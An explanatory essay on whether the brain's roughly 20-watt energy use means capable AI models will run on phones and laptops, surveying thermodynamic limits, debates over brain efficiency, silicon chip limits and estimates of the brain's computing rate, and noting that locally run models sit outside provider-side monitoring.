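# Does the brain's energy efficiency mean capable AI will run on personal devices, and what would private models do to oversight?

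## The argument from the brain and the terms it uses

Local AI runs on a phone, laptop or other computer in the user's possession, instead of on a company's servers. Small language models already run this way, but the most capable models run in data centres, large buildings full of specialised chips, and users reach them over the internet. Some people expect this to change because the human brain recognises letters, follows meaning and holds a train of thought on about 20 watts, which Riaz compares to a lightbulb in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power*. They reason that if the brain can do this on so little power, a pocket-sized device might one day do it too.

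The expectation matters for AI oversight because much of that oversight depends on companies. A company that runs a model on its own servers can read requests, refuse some of them and close a customer's account. Nobody has that control when the model runs on the customer's own laptop. This also draws many people to local AI, since their medical notes and private questions never leave the machine.

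### The argument in six steps

1. The human brain does human-level thinking on about 20 watts.
2. So physics allows human-level thinking on about 20 watts.
3. So engineers can build a machine that does it.
4. So the machine will fit into a portable device.
5. So people will run highly capable models privately.
6. So oversight that relies on providers will weaken.

Every "so" needs support of its own, and the support comes from different fields.

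The argument starts with neuroscience, where the brain's power use is better established than the amount of computation that power supports. A joule is a unit of energy, and a watt is one joule per second. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* puts the brain's needs at about 400 kilocalories a day, which is 1.7 million joules over 86,400 seconds, or a little more than 19 watts. Other estimates are lower, such as 12 watts, but the difference doesn't affect the argument. Engineers measure a computer's work in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. They measure its speed in FLOP/s and its efficiency in FLOP per joule. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, warn that the brain's efficiency in these units may remain unknown until someone defines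 a biological equivalent of the FLOP. Even then, it may be hard to determine because the brain's processes are analogue.

The brain's energy efficiency must be physically possible because the brain exists, but this proves only that living tissue can achieve it. Working out how close a silicon chip could come requires physical theory, which sets the minimum energy needed for computing.

Chiel and colleagues note that the brain uses less than a millionth of the power of the largest supercomputer. But a supercomputer works on many jobs at once, so energy per operation or per answer is a fairer measure of the efficiency gap between brains and computers. Ordinary chips waste some energy moving data between memory and processor, which are separate, whereas in the brain, as Riaz explains, synapses both store and process information.

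In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Kokotajlo argues that the brain's efficiency is almost no evidence that powerful AI will be hard to build, because evolution tends to produce efficient designs even where a simple, wasteful one would work almost as well. He was responding to people who expect AI to take a long time, but his argument also weakens the hope of running capable AI on a personal device. If engineers succeed with a wasteful design, capable AI will run first in very large data centers, and building a 20-watt version will be a separate project with its own timetable.

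The same figures can lead to the opposite conclusion. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* compares the power use of brains, laptops and supercomputers, and concludes that a machine far beyond human intelligence cannot be built with present-day semiconductors because it would need more energy than civilisation supplies. The brain's 20 watts alone are therefore weak evidence of how much power capable AI will need. Much depends on whether a machine has to imitate the brain's inner workings or only match its results.

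The relevant evidence on the step to a portable device comes from compression experiments, in which researchers shrink a model and test what it can still do. Trend data show how far models that run on personal devices trail the best models, and field reports show whether people run models privately. Legal and technical analysis is needed to establish which forms of oversight require a provider, and safeguard experiments test whether a determined user can defeat the protections inside a downloadable model.

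### One question, two computers

Suppose someone pastes a page or two of text into a chatbot and asks a question about it. Software first splits the text into *tokens*, the units that a language model reads and writes, each often a word or part of one. In this example, the input is 1,024 tokens and the answer is 256, the load that Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking pocket-scale inference* uses to time models on phones. The model is a long list of learned numbers, called *weights* or parameters, and this one has 8 billion. Its developer found those numbers by training, a separate and far larger computation done beforehand. Running the finished model to get answers is *inference*. The speeds and wattages below are round numbers for easy arithmetic, not measurements.

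Usually, the question travels to the provider's data centre, where the provider's software can check both the question and the answer for signs of misuse. This is called *provider-side monitoring*. After the question is checked, it goes to an *accelerator*, a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU). For each token, the chip does about one multiplication and one addition per weight, which comes to 16 billion FLOP per token and about 20 trillion for the whole exchange.

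Reading the model's weights from memory usually limits the speed of an answer more than arithmetic does. The model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the weights again (some designs need only part of them). At 16 bits per weight, the model fills 16 gigabytes. A chip's *memory bandwidth* is the number of bytes it can read per second. At 3,200 gigabytes a second, the chip can read the whole model 200 times a second, so a single user gets at most 200 tokens a second while most of the chip's arithmetic units sit idle.

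Providers get around this by *batching*. They process, say, 50 users' questions together, so each reading of the weights produces a token for every user. If the chip draws 1,000 watts, the 50 answers take 1.3 seconds and use about 1,280 joules, or 26 joules per user. The input takes less energy than its length suggests, because all its tokens are available from the start and the chip can process them together. At 500 trillion FLOP/s, processing the input adds 33 joules, for a total of roughly 60 joules per question.

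To run the same model on a laptop, the user needs its weights, which anyone may download if it is an *open-weight model*. Sixteen gigabytes would crowd an ordinary laptop's memory, so the user picks a version that stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. This *quantization* cuts the model to 4 gigabytes but usually reduces its accuracy somewhat. A laptop with a bandwidth of 100 gigabytes a second can read those weights 25 times a second. Each reading serves only one user, so the answer takes about ten seconds, although the arithmetic alone would take less than half a second at 10 trillion FLOP/s. Processing the input adds less than two seconds. At 30 watts, the laptop uses about 360 joules in total.

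So the machine with the far lower wattage uses about six times as much energy per answer. Counting the energy used by cooling and the rest of the server would narrow the gap. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) reports a difference in the same direction, with local accelerators delivering at least 1.4 times less per watt than cloud accelerators running the same model. A brain uses about 240 joules in the twelve seconds that the laptop needs. It is easy to find a laptop that draws as many watts as a brain, but that does not show how much each does with a joule.

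Sharing is also the core of the industry's case against local AI. In *Sam Altman Absolutely Hates the Idea of People Running Their Own AI*, Tangermann (2026) quotes Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that many people want local inference, but that the world should seek "maximum utilization in the cloud" while memory chips are scarce. Altman sells cloud AI, and Tangermann's article is openly hostile to him, but the engineering point is sound because memory in a home computer sits idle when its owner isn't using it. This is an argument about cost, though, and people who want privacy may be willing to pay for it.

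They are paying for a *local private model*, one that runs on the user's own device, where no provider can see or stop its use. Some rules apply earlier in a model's life. A *compute threshold*, for instance, is an amount of training computation that can trigger legal duties for the developer, but it does not by itself show where copies of the weights later run.

An 8-billion-weight model is small compared with DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model with 284 billion weights. *How the DwarfStar Project Fits 284-Billion Parameter AI on Your Laptop* (Horsey, 2026) describes a project that runs this larger model on a MacBook. At 16 bits per weight, the model would need 568 gigabytes. The project stores the less critical parts at 2 bits per weight and the essential parts at higher precision. Even if every weight were stored at 2 bits, the model would need 71 gigabytes, far more than any phone's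 memory.

### What counts as a personal device

Artificial Analysis sorts the machines that run AI models by the power they draw:

| Class | Power |
|---|---|
| Mobile phones | 2–20 watts |
| Laptops and workstations | 15 watts–2 kilowatts |
| Data-centre systems | 700 watts–600 kilowatts |

The classes overlap at the edges, so the brain's 20 watts fall at the top of the phone range and near the bottom of the laptop range. Memory separates the classes as much as power does. The phone tests use phones with 12 gigabytes of memory and include only models that fit into 8 gigabytes after quantization.

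A gaming GPU is consumer hardware, but it isn't portable, since it draws hundreds of watts and sits in a desktop computer plugged into the wall. The distinction matters because much of the debate concerns gaming computers, not phones. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, for example, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) gave a 75% chance that one gaming computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090 card would be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant a machine able to do innovative science at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann. A commenter replied that AGI would need 100 such cards because memory bandwidth, not arithmetic, sets the limit.

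If Byrnes is right, the argument could be wrong about portability and its conclusion about oversight would still hold, because a provider can't see what runs on a home desktop any more than what runs on a phone. When he wrote his essay, people had apparently bought about 130,000 of these cards for home use, mostly for gaming.

### Three claims in one sentence

"Capable AI will run on a laptop" can mean at least three different things, and the brain supports them very unequally.

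*Physical possibility* is the claim that some machine with a laptop's size and power use could do human-level thinking, given perfect knowledge of how to build and program it. The claim includes no date by which such a machine would exist. The brain is strong evidence for something close to this claim.

*Later arrival* is the claim that abilities which need a data centre today will reach personal devices some years from now. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given date. The *consumer lag* is the time between a frontier model reaching a level of performance and a model on consumer hardware matching it. The brain is little help in judging later arrival, so the case for it depends on trend data. *Intelligence per Watt* reports that local models can already answer 88.7% of everyday single-turn queries, which need only one reply. Such queries are much easier than a task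 that takes a day.

*Same-date parity* is the claim that the best AI models at any given time will run on personal devices at that time. The brain's efficiency is no reason to believe this. A discovery that lets a laptop's chip do more thinking will usually let a hundred thousand chips in a data centre do more as well, so data centres should still run better models unless extra computation stops improving them.

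Private models can raise concerns about oversight even if they never match the largest systems. Byrnes considers the objection that larger systems will always be smarter, so only the balance between large and small actors matters. He answers that the ability to make a pandemic is mainly a question of absolute skill. Once a small system can do it, a smarter one elsewhere helps only if its owners use it to protect everyone. He doubts they would, since powerful institutions have so far failed to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. He also considers the objection that the earliest AGIs will barely run on the world's biggest clusters, which would leave time to prepare with their help. He replies that a startup or university group might reach AGI first on modest hardware. His first answer seems stronger, but it makes the length of the consumer lag important, because defenders can use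 the better models to prepare during that time.

Jacob Cannell argues that the brain is close to the physical limits of efficiency. A short exchange beneath one of his essays shows how easily the claims can be confused. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote there that with the right knowledge people could build AGI at once, and that it would "probably even run on my laptop". Cannell replied that this was "probably impossible", much like running the full Google search engine on a 2021 laptop. Kokotajlo then withdrew the laptop claim for all practical purposes, but maintained that it was possible in principle if God himself wrote the code. The two nearly agreed on what was practical but had not settled what was physically possible. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* rejects Cannell's energy analysis.

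## Theory: what physics allows a 20-watt computer to do

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit. A bit is a 0 or a 1, and erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, as a computer does when it clears memory for reuse. Rolf Landauer worked out this minimum in 1961, and most arguments about how efficient a brain or a chip could be start from his result.

### The Landauer limit

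The derivation needs only entropy and temperature. A system's entropy is the logarithm of the number of states it could be in, multiplied by Boltzmann's constant *k*, which is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has two possible states, so its entropy is *k* ln 2. After erasure it has one possible state and no entropy. But total entropy never falls, so the surroundings must gain at least the *k* ln 2 that the bit lost. Jess Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, explains in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020) that temperature is the exchange rate between energy and entropy. Pushing entropy into surroundings at temperature *T* costs *T* times that entropy in energy, so erasing one bit costs at least

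*E* = *kT* ln 2

At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, the minimum energy to erase one bit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Twenty watts would be enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. According to Riedel, body temperature is the right one to use even on a cold day, because the brain has to expel its entropy through the blood and skull. A 20-watt phone at room temperature would get only a few per cent more erasures a second.

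The heat from one erasure is so small that nobody measured it for half a century. The physicists who first measured it used a laser to trap a tiny bead in a double well and tracked it as it flipped between the two sides (Johnston 2012, *Wiping data will cost you energy*).

The figure of 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second is an upper limit for the brain, which probably performs far fewer. Joseph Carlsmith, a research analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked whether it also limits the computing power needed to match a brain. He rounded it up to 10²² and reasoned that if a computer needs at most one FLOP to reproduce what the brain does with each erasure, then 10²² FLOP/s should be enough. Riedel thought this very reasonable, because useful thinking discards a great deal of information. For example, when a rock flies towards someone's head, trillions of photons bounce off it, and the brain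 has to reduce them to a decision about which way to dodge.

The physicist Jared Kaplan also accepts the bound but considers it extremely loose. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020), he compares it to using the world's population to cap the number of fraudulent votes in a US presidential election. He expects the true figure to be many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) lower, because most of the brain's computation probably consists of signals passing between neurons. He still thinks the bound is useful for answering people who say we have no idea how much computing the brain does.

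David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute points out in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020) that Landauer's formula covers a special case, with two equally likely states and surroundings at a single temperature. The general minimum is *kT* times the drop in entropy, measured in nats, and any real process dissipates more. The brain also takes in new information all the time, and its bits are correlated, so a rigorous calculation would be a large research project. Wolpert accepts Carlsmith's calculation as a first rough ceiling, and he too expects it to be a large overestimate.

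Riedel gives two reasons for thinking so. Much of the brain's energy goes on keeping cells alive, which produces entropy without computing anything. The nerve that tells a leg to kick also burns far more energy than the few bits in the message require. Ribosomes, which build the cell's proteins, are more efficient. Wolpert and his co-authors found them only about a hundred times less efficient than Landauer's bound. He expects neurons to be much worse, but says he doesn't know.

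### How close is the brain to the limit?

A well-designed 20-watt machine could in principle think much better than a person if the brain falls far short of what 20 watts allows. If the brain is already near the practical limit, such a machine could do little more than match it, and would probably have to work in much the same way.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects AI to destroy humanity, estimates in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit, or nearly six orders of magnitude. He attributes this to neurons having to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of nerve fibre before they can fire again. Jacob Cannell disagrees, arguing in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain, for its size, is within about one order of magnitude of the limit.

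Cannell's first point is that heat jostles every switch, so a switch that uses very little energy often ends up in the wrong state. At 0.02 electronvolts (one electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules), close to the bare Landauer limit, Cannell's error rate is 49%, no better than chance. At 0.1 electronvolts it is 1%, and at 1 electronvolt errors are rare enough for digital logic. A reliable switch therefore needs about fifty times the energy of the Landauer limit.

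Cannell argues that a synapse, the junction between two neurons, multiplies the incoming signal by a stored strength, much as an AI model multiplies a number by a weight. The brain does this in analogue form, representing the size of the signal by the number of charged particles. Random noise in that number limits the precision, and Cannell calculates that matching an 8-bit digital multiplication takes about 100,000 particles. At 0.1 electronvolts each, one multiplication uses 10,000 electronvolts, and he puts the minimum power for all the brain's synapses at 0.1 to 1 watt. This estimate depends heavily on the choice of 8 bits, because the energy required rises exponentially with precision. Direct measurements in the hippocampus suggest about 5 bits on average, though Cannell argues that the most precise synapses account for most of the energy.

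Sending bits along the brain's wiring also takes energy. Cannell models a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and each tile uses up to 1 electronvolt to pass a bit to the next. His figures imply that one brain has about a million kilometres of nerve fibre, carrying 10 bits a second on average. That works out to 10¹⁸ nanometres × 10 bits per second × roughly 10⁻¹⁹ joules, or about 1 watt. Wiring and synapses together therefore need at least 1 or 2 watts, perhaps, while he estimates that the brain runs on about 10.

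In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a commenter called DaemonicSigil disputes every step. On reliability, DaemonicSigil argues that a computer can use 1 electronvolt to hold a bit securely and then recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, because only *kT* ln 2 has to turn into heat. Cannell replied that brains and ordinary chips recover none of it. In *time and energy costs to erase a bit*, DaemonicSigil then calculated that a slow enough process could erase a bit reliably using about *kT* of energy. Cannell didn't accept the calculation.

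Mike Frank, a researcher whose work both had cited, later joined the discussion. He wrote that erasure closer to the minimum is possible in theory but usually takes longer, and that most analyses leave out the energy needed to run the control mechanism. Cannell's factor of fifty therefore describes conventional machines and is not a law of nature. It is still unknown whether a useful computer could avoid that extra energy use.

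On synapses, DaemonicSigil points out that physics doesn't require multiplication to be analogue. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally erases at most 16 bits, so the minimum energy needed is less than 0.32 electronvolts, a tiny fraction of Cannell's figure. Cannell replies that nobody can build a multiplier that way. He estimates that a digital circuit doing everything a synapse does, including storing and adjusting its own strength, would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors or more.

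Moving a bit, as wires do, does not require erasing it. For example, a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell accepted that light and superconductors can carry signals with very little loss, but he considers them impractical for the short, dense connections inside a chip. He also conceded that he should speak of "limits for conventional computation", which settles the largest part of the disagreement. Neither side now claims that the brain is near the limit for every possible machine, though it may be near the limit for conventional ones.

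#### The argument over wires

The dispute continued when *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) invited people to check the physics. *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (Byrnes, 2023) gives the best-developed criticism. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, while a signal in a wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to stand out from the noise. Chips use the higher voltage for both because it is easy. The energy lost in a wire rises with the square of the voltage, so a voltage about 700 times too high loses roughly 500,000 times as much energy as necessary.

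Cannell was encouraged that his tile model gives about the right energy for real chips. Byrnes gets a similar number without tiles, using only the 500 millivolts. He also rejects the idea that a bit hops from tile to tile, because in wires as short as a chip's, the voltage rises almost everywhere at once.

Another prizewinning entry checked Cannell's figure against a real product, a hundred-metre coaxial cable. Of 1 watt of signal sent into the cable, 94 milliwatts come out and 906 milliwatts become heat. Under those conditions, the cable could in theory carry about 160 billion bits a second. It would therefore lose about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), some 200 times less than the 10 femtojoules at the bottom of Cannell's range. Cannell replied that he had been discussing nanometre-scale wires, that a thick cable is more efficient because it takes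 up more space, and that he regretted having called his figure fundamental.

Gietelink Oldenziel, who calls himself a layman, began the contest very sympathetic to Cannell and ended it much more sceptical. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), he judges the tile model "likely invalid" but finds many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible. That seems fair. No physical law sets the energy a wire must use per nanometre, but a designer who wants wires that are thin, fast, dense and efficient all at once faces hard choices. Better wires alone also wouldn't achieve Yudkowsky's six orders of magnitude. Cannell attributes about 90% of the energy use to wiring, in which case wires that used no energy would save a factor of ten.

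#### What a synapse is worth

Yudkowsky, who also took part in the prize thread, doubted that a spike is anywhere near the most efficient way to send a signal. A single spike releases about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules at a synapse and sends thousands of ions through the cell membrane, and the neuron then has to pump them all back. Cannell answered that the synapse also reads a stored weight, multiplies by it and updates it, and he thinks the large number of particles gives the multiplication its precision. Yudkowsky wasn't persuaded that any of this requires so many particles.

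A third commenter raised what looks like the crux, which is that a faithful simulation of a synapse may need an 8-bit multiplication even if thinking doesn't. Similarly, if simulating the particles in a box of gas takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, that doesn't mean the gas is performing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s of useful computation. Cannell regards this as a question about the brain's software, not its hardware, and he has separate arguments, which he describes as softer, that the software is also efficient. The thread did not resolve the question. It matters more for a personal device than any question about wires, because a machine that can skip most of the brain's operations doesn't need the brain's efficiency at each one.

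Byrnes doubted that the energy debate was worth having. Even if an AI server used a thousand times as much power as a brain, he wrote, its electricity would cost less per hour than his local minimum wage. This is a good argument about data centres, but no phone or laptop can draw 20 kilowatts.

### What silicon can reach

Almost all processors use a technology called CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor), in which transistors switch by charging and discharging tiny amounts of capacitance. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate how efficient this kind of chip can ever become. Ege Erdil was also one of the winners of the brain-efficiency prize. Their method is to add up the two main energy costs of one operation:

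*E* = (*Q* × *N*) + (*C* × *L* × *N* × *V*²)

The first bracket covers the transistors, with *Q* the energy lost per switch and *N* the number of switches. The second covers the wires, with *C* the capacitance per metre, *L* the average length of a wire and *V* the voltage. The formula counts one wire for each switch. Ho and colleagues chose a plausible range for every quantity:

| Quantity | Most favourable value | Least favourable value |
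|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules | 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Switches per 4-bit operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ farads | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads |
| Average wire length | 12.5 nanometres | 190 nanometres |
| Voltage | 0.1 volts | 0.6 volts |

They then drew values at random from these ranges many times. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule for very coarse 4-bit numbers. They assume that an operation on 16-bit numbers uses sixteen times as much energy, which leaves room for about a 200-fold improvement on Nvidia's H100, a leading data-centre GPU when they wrote. One standard deviation of uncertainty is 0.7 orders of magnitude, so the possible improvement could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. GPUs have doubled their efficiency about every 2.7 years, and at that pace a 200-fold improvement would take about two decades.

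At the central estimate, a 20-watt chip could do as much 16-bit arithmetic as about six H100s, which draw 700 watts each. But the estimate mostly leaves out the energy needed to fetch data from memory, because Ho and colleagues wanted an upper bound and counted only the short wires inside the arithmetic units. They estimate that memory access takes about 5 picojoules per bit in current hardware (a picojoule is 10⁻¹² joules). An 8-billion-weight model stored at 4 bits per weight has to read 32 billion bits for every token, which takes 0.16 joules. The arithmetic for that token would take about 3 millionths of a joule on a chip at the limit.

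So with today's memory, a 20-watt device could generate about 125 tokens a second from this small model, however efficient its arithmetic became. It could generate little more than one token a second from a model a hundred times larger that reads all its weights for each token. Cannell estimates that a GPU running a model the size of the brain would use 300 kilowatts just to read the weights a hundred times a second from memory 3 centimetres away. The brain avoids this energy use by keeping each weight at the synapse that uses it. Chips that compute inside their memory would also keep weights where they are used, but Ho and colleagues exclude them from their estimate, along with analogue and optical designs.

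Their result also weakens an argument in Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*. Cannell says that if the brain were six orders of magnitude from the limit, chips should have become more efficient than the brain long before they stopped improving. Instead, he says, they are nearing the end of their improvement while still less efficient. But a CMOS chip at the central estimate would still spend enough energy on each 4-bit operation to erase about 70,000 bits. Chips can stop improving far above the thermodynamic limit for reasons specific to chips, so a stall in their progress is little evidence of how close the brain is to that limit.

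Reversible computing is the most radical way around these limits. Landauer's limit applies to erasure, so a computer that never erases its intermediate results could in principle avoid most of the energy loss. *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures* traces the idea to Charles Bennett, who began studying algorithms built from reversible steps in 1973. The machine keeps enough information to undo each step, copies out the answer, and then runs backwards to restore its memory to the starting state. Wolpert thinks this can't work, because reusing the machine requires erasing the old input and everything stored along the way. Riedel disagrees, since the intermediate results are usually far larger than the input and the answer, and he estimates a slowdown of only two or three times. Riedel seems right about the logic, because running backwards clears the intermediate results without erasing them. But a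 chip that wastes thousands of *kT* on every operation gains almost nothing from saving one of them, and Frank, who champions the field, says it still needs a lot of work to be shown practical.

No known law of physics forbids a 20-watt machine that thinks as well as a person, but that doesn't show that anyone can build one. One way to get the low-voltage wires that Byrnes describes, for example, is to put a microscopic voltage converter in front of every transistor. A group at IBM worked on such a device, which Byrnes considers sound in principle, but appears to have abandoned it. At the central estimate for CMOS, 20 watts would support about 10¹⁷ coarse operations a second. Whether that is plenty or far too few depends on how much computing the brain does, which can't be worked out from the physical limits alone.

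## Neuroscience: the brain's energy use and estimates of its computing rate

Physiologists can't measure a living brain's power directly, so they calculate it from the oxygen the brain takes from the blood. They measure how much blood flows through the brain each minute and how much oxygen the blood loses on the way. Seymour Kety, who pioneered the method in the 1940s, measured the flow by having people breathe a little nitrous oxide and tracking how quickly it built up in the blood leaving the head. *Where Is the Oxygen?*, a 2025 review, gives his average as 3.5 millilitres of oxygen per minute for every 100 grams of brain.

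A 1.4-kilogram brain uses about 49 millilitres of oxygen a minute, about a fifth of what the whole body needs at rest, by Kety's estimate. Burning glucose releases about 21 joules per millilitre of oxygen, so the brain uses about 1,030 joules a minute, or 17 watts. People usually round this up to 20 watts.

Hard thinking barely changes the brain's power use. The neurologist Marcus Raichle writes in *The restless brain* that a change in mental activity often raises the brain's energy use by less than 5%, or under 1 watt. A laptop's power use, by contrast, rises steeply when it starts work. In the twelve seconds a laptop spends on a question, a brain uses 240 joules. Perhaps 12 of those come from the effort of thinking about the question, and the brain would have used the rest anyway.

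### Where the energy goes

Cells convert glucose into ATP, the molecule that powers most of their machinery. According to *Brain Temperature*, about 40% of the glucose's energy goes into making ATP and the rest becomes heat. So if the brain uses 20 watts of glucose, its cells get about 8 watts from ATP.

Most of the energy for signalling goes on pumping. A neuron keeps sodium ions outside its membrane and lets some rush in when it sends or receives a signal. It then spends one ATP molecule for every three ions it pumps back out. Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, used this to estimate what each part of signalling costs in a rodent. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, later revised the shares for the cerebral cortex:

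| Use of signalling energy | 2001 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Action potentials (the spikes that neurons send) | 47% | 21% |
| Receiving signals at synapses | 34% | 50% |
| Keeping neurons ready to fire | 13% | 20% |
| Releasing and recycling transmitter chemicals | 6% | 9% |

The 2001 budget relied on old measurements of a giant nerve fibre in the squid, where a spike lets in four times as much sodium as it needs. In neurons of the mammalian cortex, it lets in only 1.24 times as much. Spikes therefore use less energy than Attwell and Laughlin thought, and everything else accounts for a larger share of the total. The new budget may need correcting too, since *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* suggests that earlier work underestimated the energy used to recycle transmitter.

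These percentages leave out the energy that cells use to maintain themselves, which is between a quarter and a half of the brain's total. To find out how that energy is used, Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, blocked one maintenance process after another in slices of young rat brain and measured the change in oxygen use. Rebuilding the cells' internal skeleton used the most energy, while making proteins used little. A computer needs none of this maintenance, so perhaps 10 to 15 of the brain's 20 watts go to work that a machine would have to imitate.

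In a 2021 paper, preprinted as *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, William Levy and Victoria Calvert estimate that computation in the human cortex uses only 0.1 watts of ATP, while communication uses 3.5 watts, or 35 times as much. Communication here includes sending spikes along nerve fibres and releasing transmitter.

A tenth of a watt would not necessarily be enough for a machine to think, because it must also get each signal to the place that needs it, and chips use a lot of energy to move data too. The split between computation and communication also depends on what counts as computation. Howarth and colleagues assign half of the signalling energy to the receiving side of the synapse, where an engineer might say the multiplying happens. In an earlier paper, *Neural Computation at the Thermal Limit* (2014), Levy, Berger and Fleidervish calculated that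 a neuron uses at least ten million times the Landauer limit per bit. They attributed 99.998% of that energy to communication within the neuron, which left a small part of its work close to the limit.

### Carlsmith's four methods

The brain's energy use alone isn't enough to work out how many operations it performs per second. The most thorough estimate is in Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, which he wrote for Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He uses four methods to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to do everything the brain can do.

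His *mechanistic method* counts what the brain's parts do. He assumes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals crossing synapses every second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The *functional method* starts from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, such as the retina or part of the visual cortex, and scales up to the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this method less weight because it's unclear whether the artificial version does the whole job, and the retina may not be typical of the brain. He treats estimates from the visual cortex as weak evidence that the mechanistic range isn't much too low. Some recent models of retinal neurons suggest higher figures, but he trusts them even less.

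The *limit method* uses energy and the Landauer limit to derive a ceiling of about 10²². The *communication method* uses the amount of information moving around the brain as evidence of its computing capacity. Carlsmith mentions the communication method mainly to encourage others to work on it.

His central figure is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the midpoint of the mechanistic range on a logarithmic scale. This is also roughly his median estimate for running one particular type of brain model. He thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, and sees a less than 10% chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹. He found the arguments for a lower figure stronger than those for a higher one, but warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers. He is a philosopher by training and says the science is "very far from settled".

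The estimate assumes that someone has the right software, which may be very hard to create, and that memory never slows the processor. Less computation might also be enough, because the most efficient way to do what a brain does may work nothing like a brain.

Carlsmith's figures suggest roughly how fast a 20-watt chip would have to run to match the brain. If Ho and colleagues are right about the limits of ordinary silicon, such a chip could eventually do about 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. That is six times Carlsmith's central figure but well below the top of his range. An H100 already does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but it uses 700 watts. On the central estimate, then, silicon could eventually match the brain's computing rate at the brain's power. If the true figure is 10¹⁷, matching it at that power would require lower-precision arithmetic or a different kind of chip.

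### One gaming card or a hundred

Steven Byrnes uses the same multiplication but argues for lower values. He counts 10¹⁴ synapses, because the higher figure comes from treating every neuron like the large pyramidal cells of the cortex, which have thousands of synapses each. He thinks 0.1 spikes a second is a better average than 1. He also allows only one FLOP per signal, since in some models synapses and dendrites do little more than simple logic. The result is 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

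Byrnes suspects that even this is far too high. He thinks copying neurons one by one is like multiplying two numbers on a laptop by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator, which takes vastly longer than multiplying them directly. He gives the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A perfectly faithful imitation needed a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times faster, but rougher imitations had played the same games well on the 25-megahertz PCs of the 1990s. Byrnes would divide the estimate by perhaps 100 for this, a number he admits he doesn't justify. He therefore calls 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound. An RTX 4090 gaming card runs at 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

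David Dalrymple, one of the experts Carlsmith interviewed, would allow about 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, or 10¹⁷ FLOP per second in total, mainly to account for learning. Learning involves complicated chemical changes inside the synapse, which may be too slow to affect the current thought but still shape what the brain remembers. His estimate would be much lower for a machine that never learned. Byrnes can't rely fully on that lower estimate, because he believes real AGI will have to keep learning as it runs. He guesses instead that the most detailed kind of learning matters for fewer than 1% of the signals crossing synapses.

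Cannell accepts 10¹⁴ signals a second as a fair estimate but objects that a GPU can't process them at one FLOP each. A GPU reaches its advertised speed only when multiplying full grids of numbers, and the brain's connections are sparse, so most entries in such a grid would be zero. Cannell thinks 10¹⁴ synapses would need at least 10¹⁵ entries. The GPU would have to process every entry 100 times a second, even though most neurons are silent at any moment. (Attwell and Laughlin predict that at most 15% are active at once, because more would use too much energy.) That makes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes's figure.

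Memory bandwidth is a second problem. A GPU serving only one user must read about one byte from memory for every operation, because it cannot reuse the weights it reads for other users' requests. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, it would need to read 10¹⁴ bytes a second, but an RTX 4090 can read only 10¹². Cannell therefore expects one brain-sized model to need a hundred cards.

Sharing one network among many agents would help a data centre much more than a private owner. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell describes about 1,000 GPUs running 1,000 agents that share a brain-sized network, at roughly 1 kilowatt per agent. But he says that a single agent would cost about as much to run as all 1,000, so someone who wanted to run one at home would need close to a megawatt.

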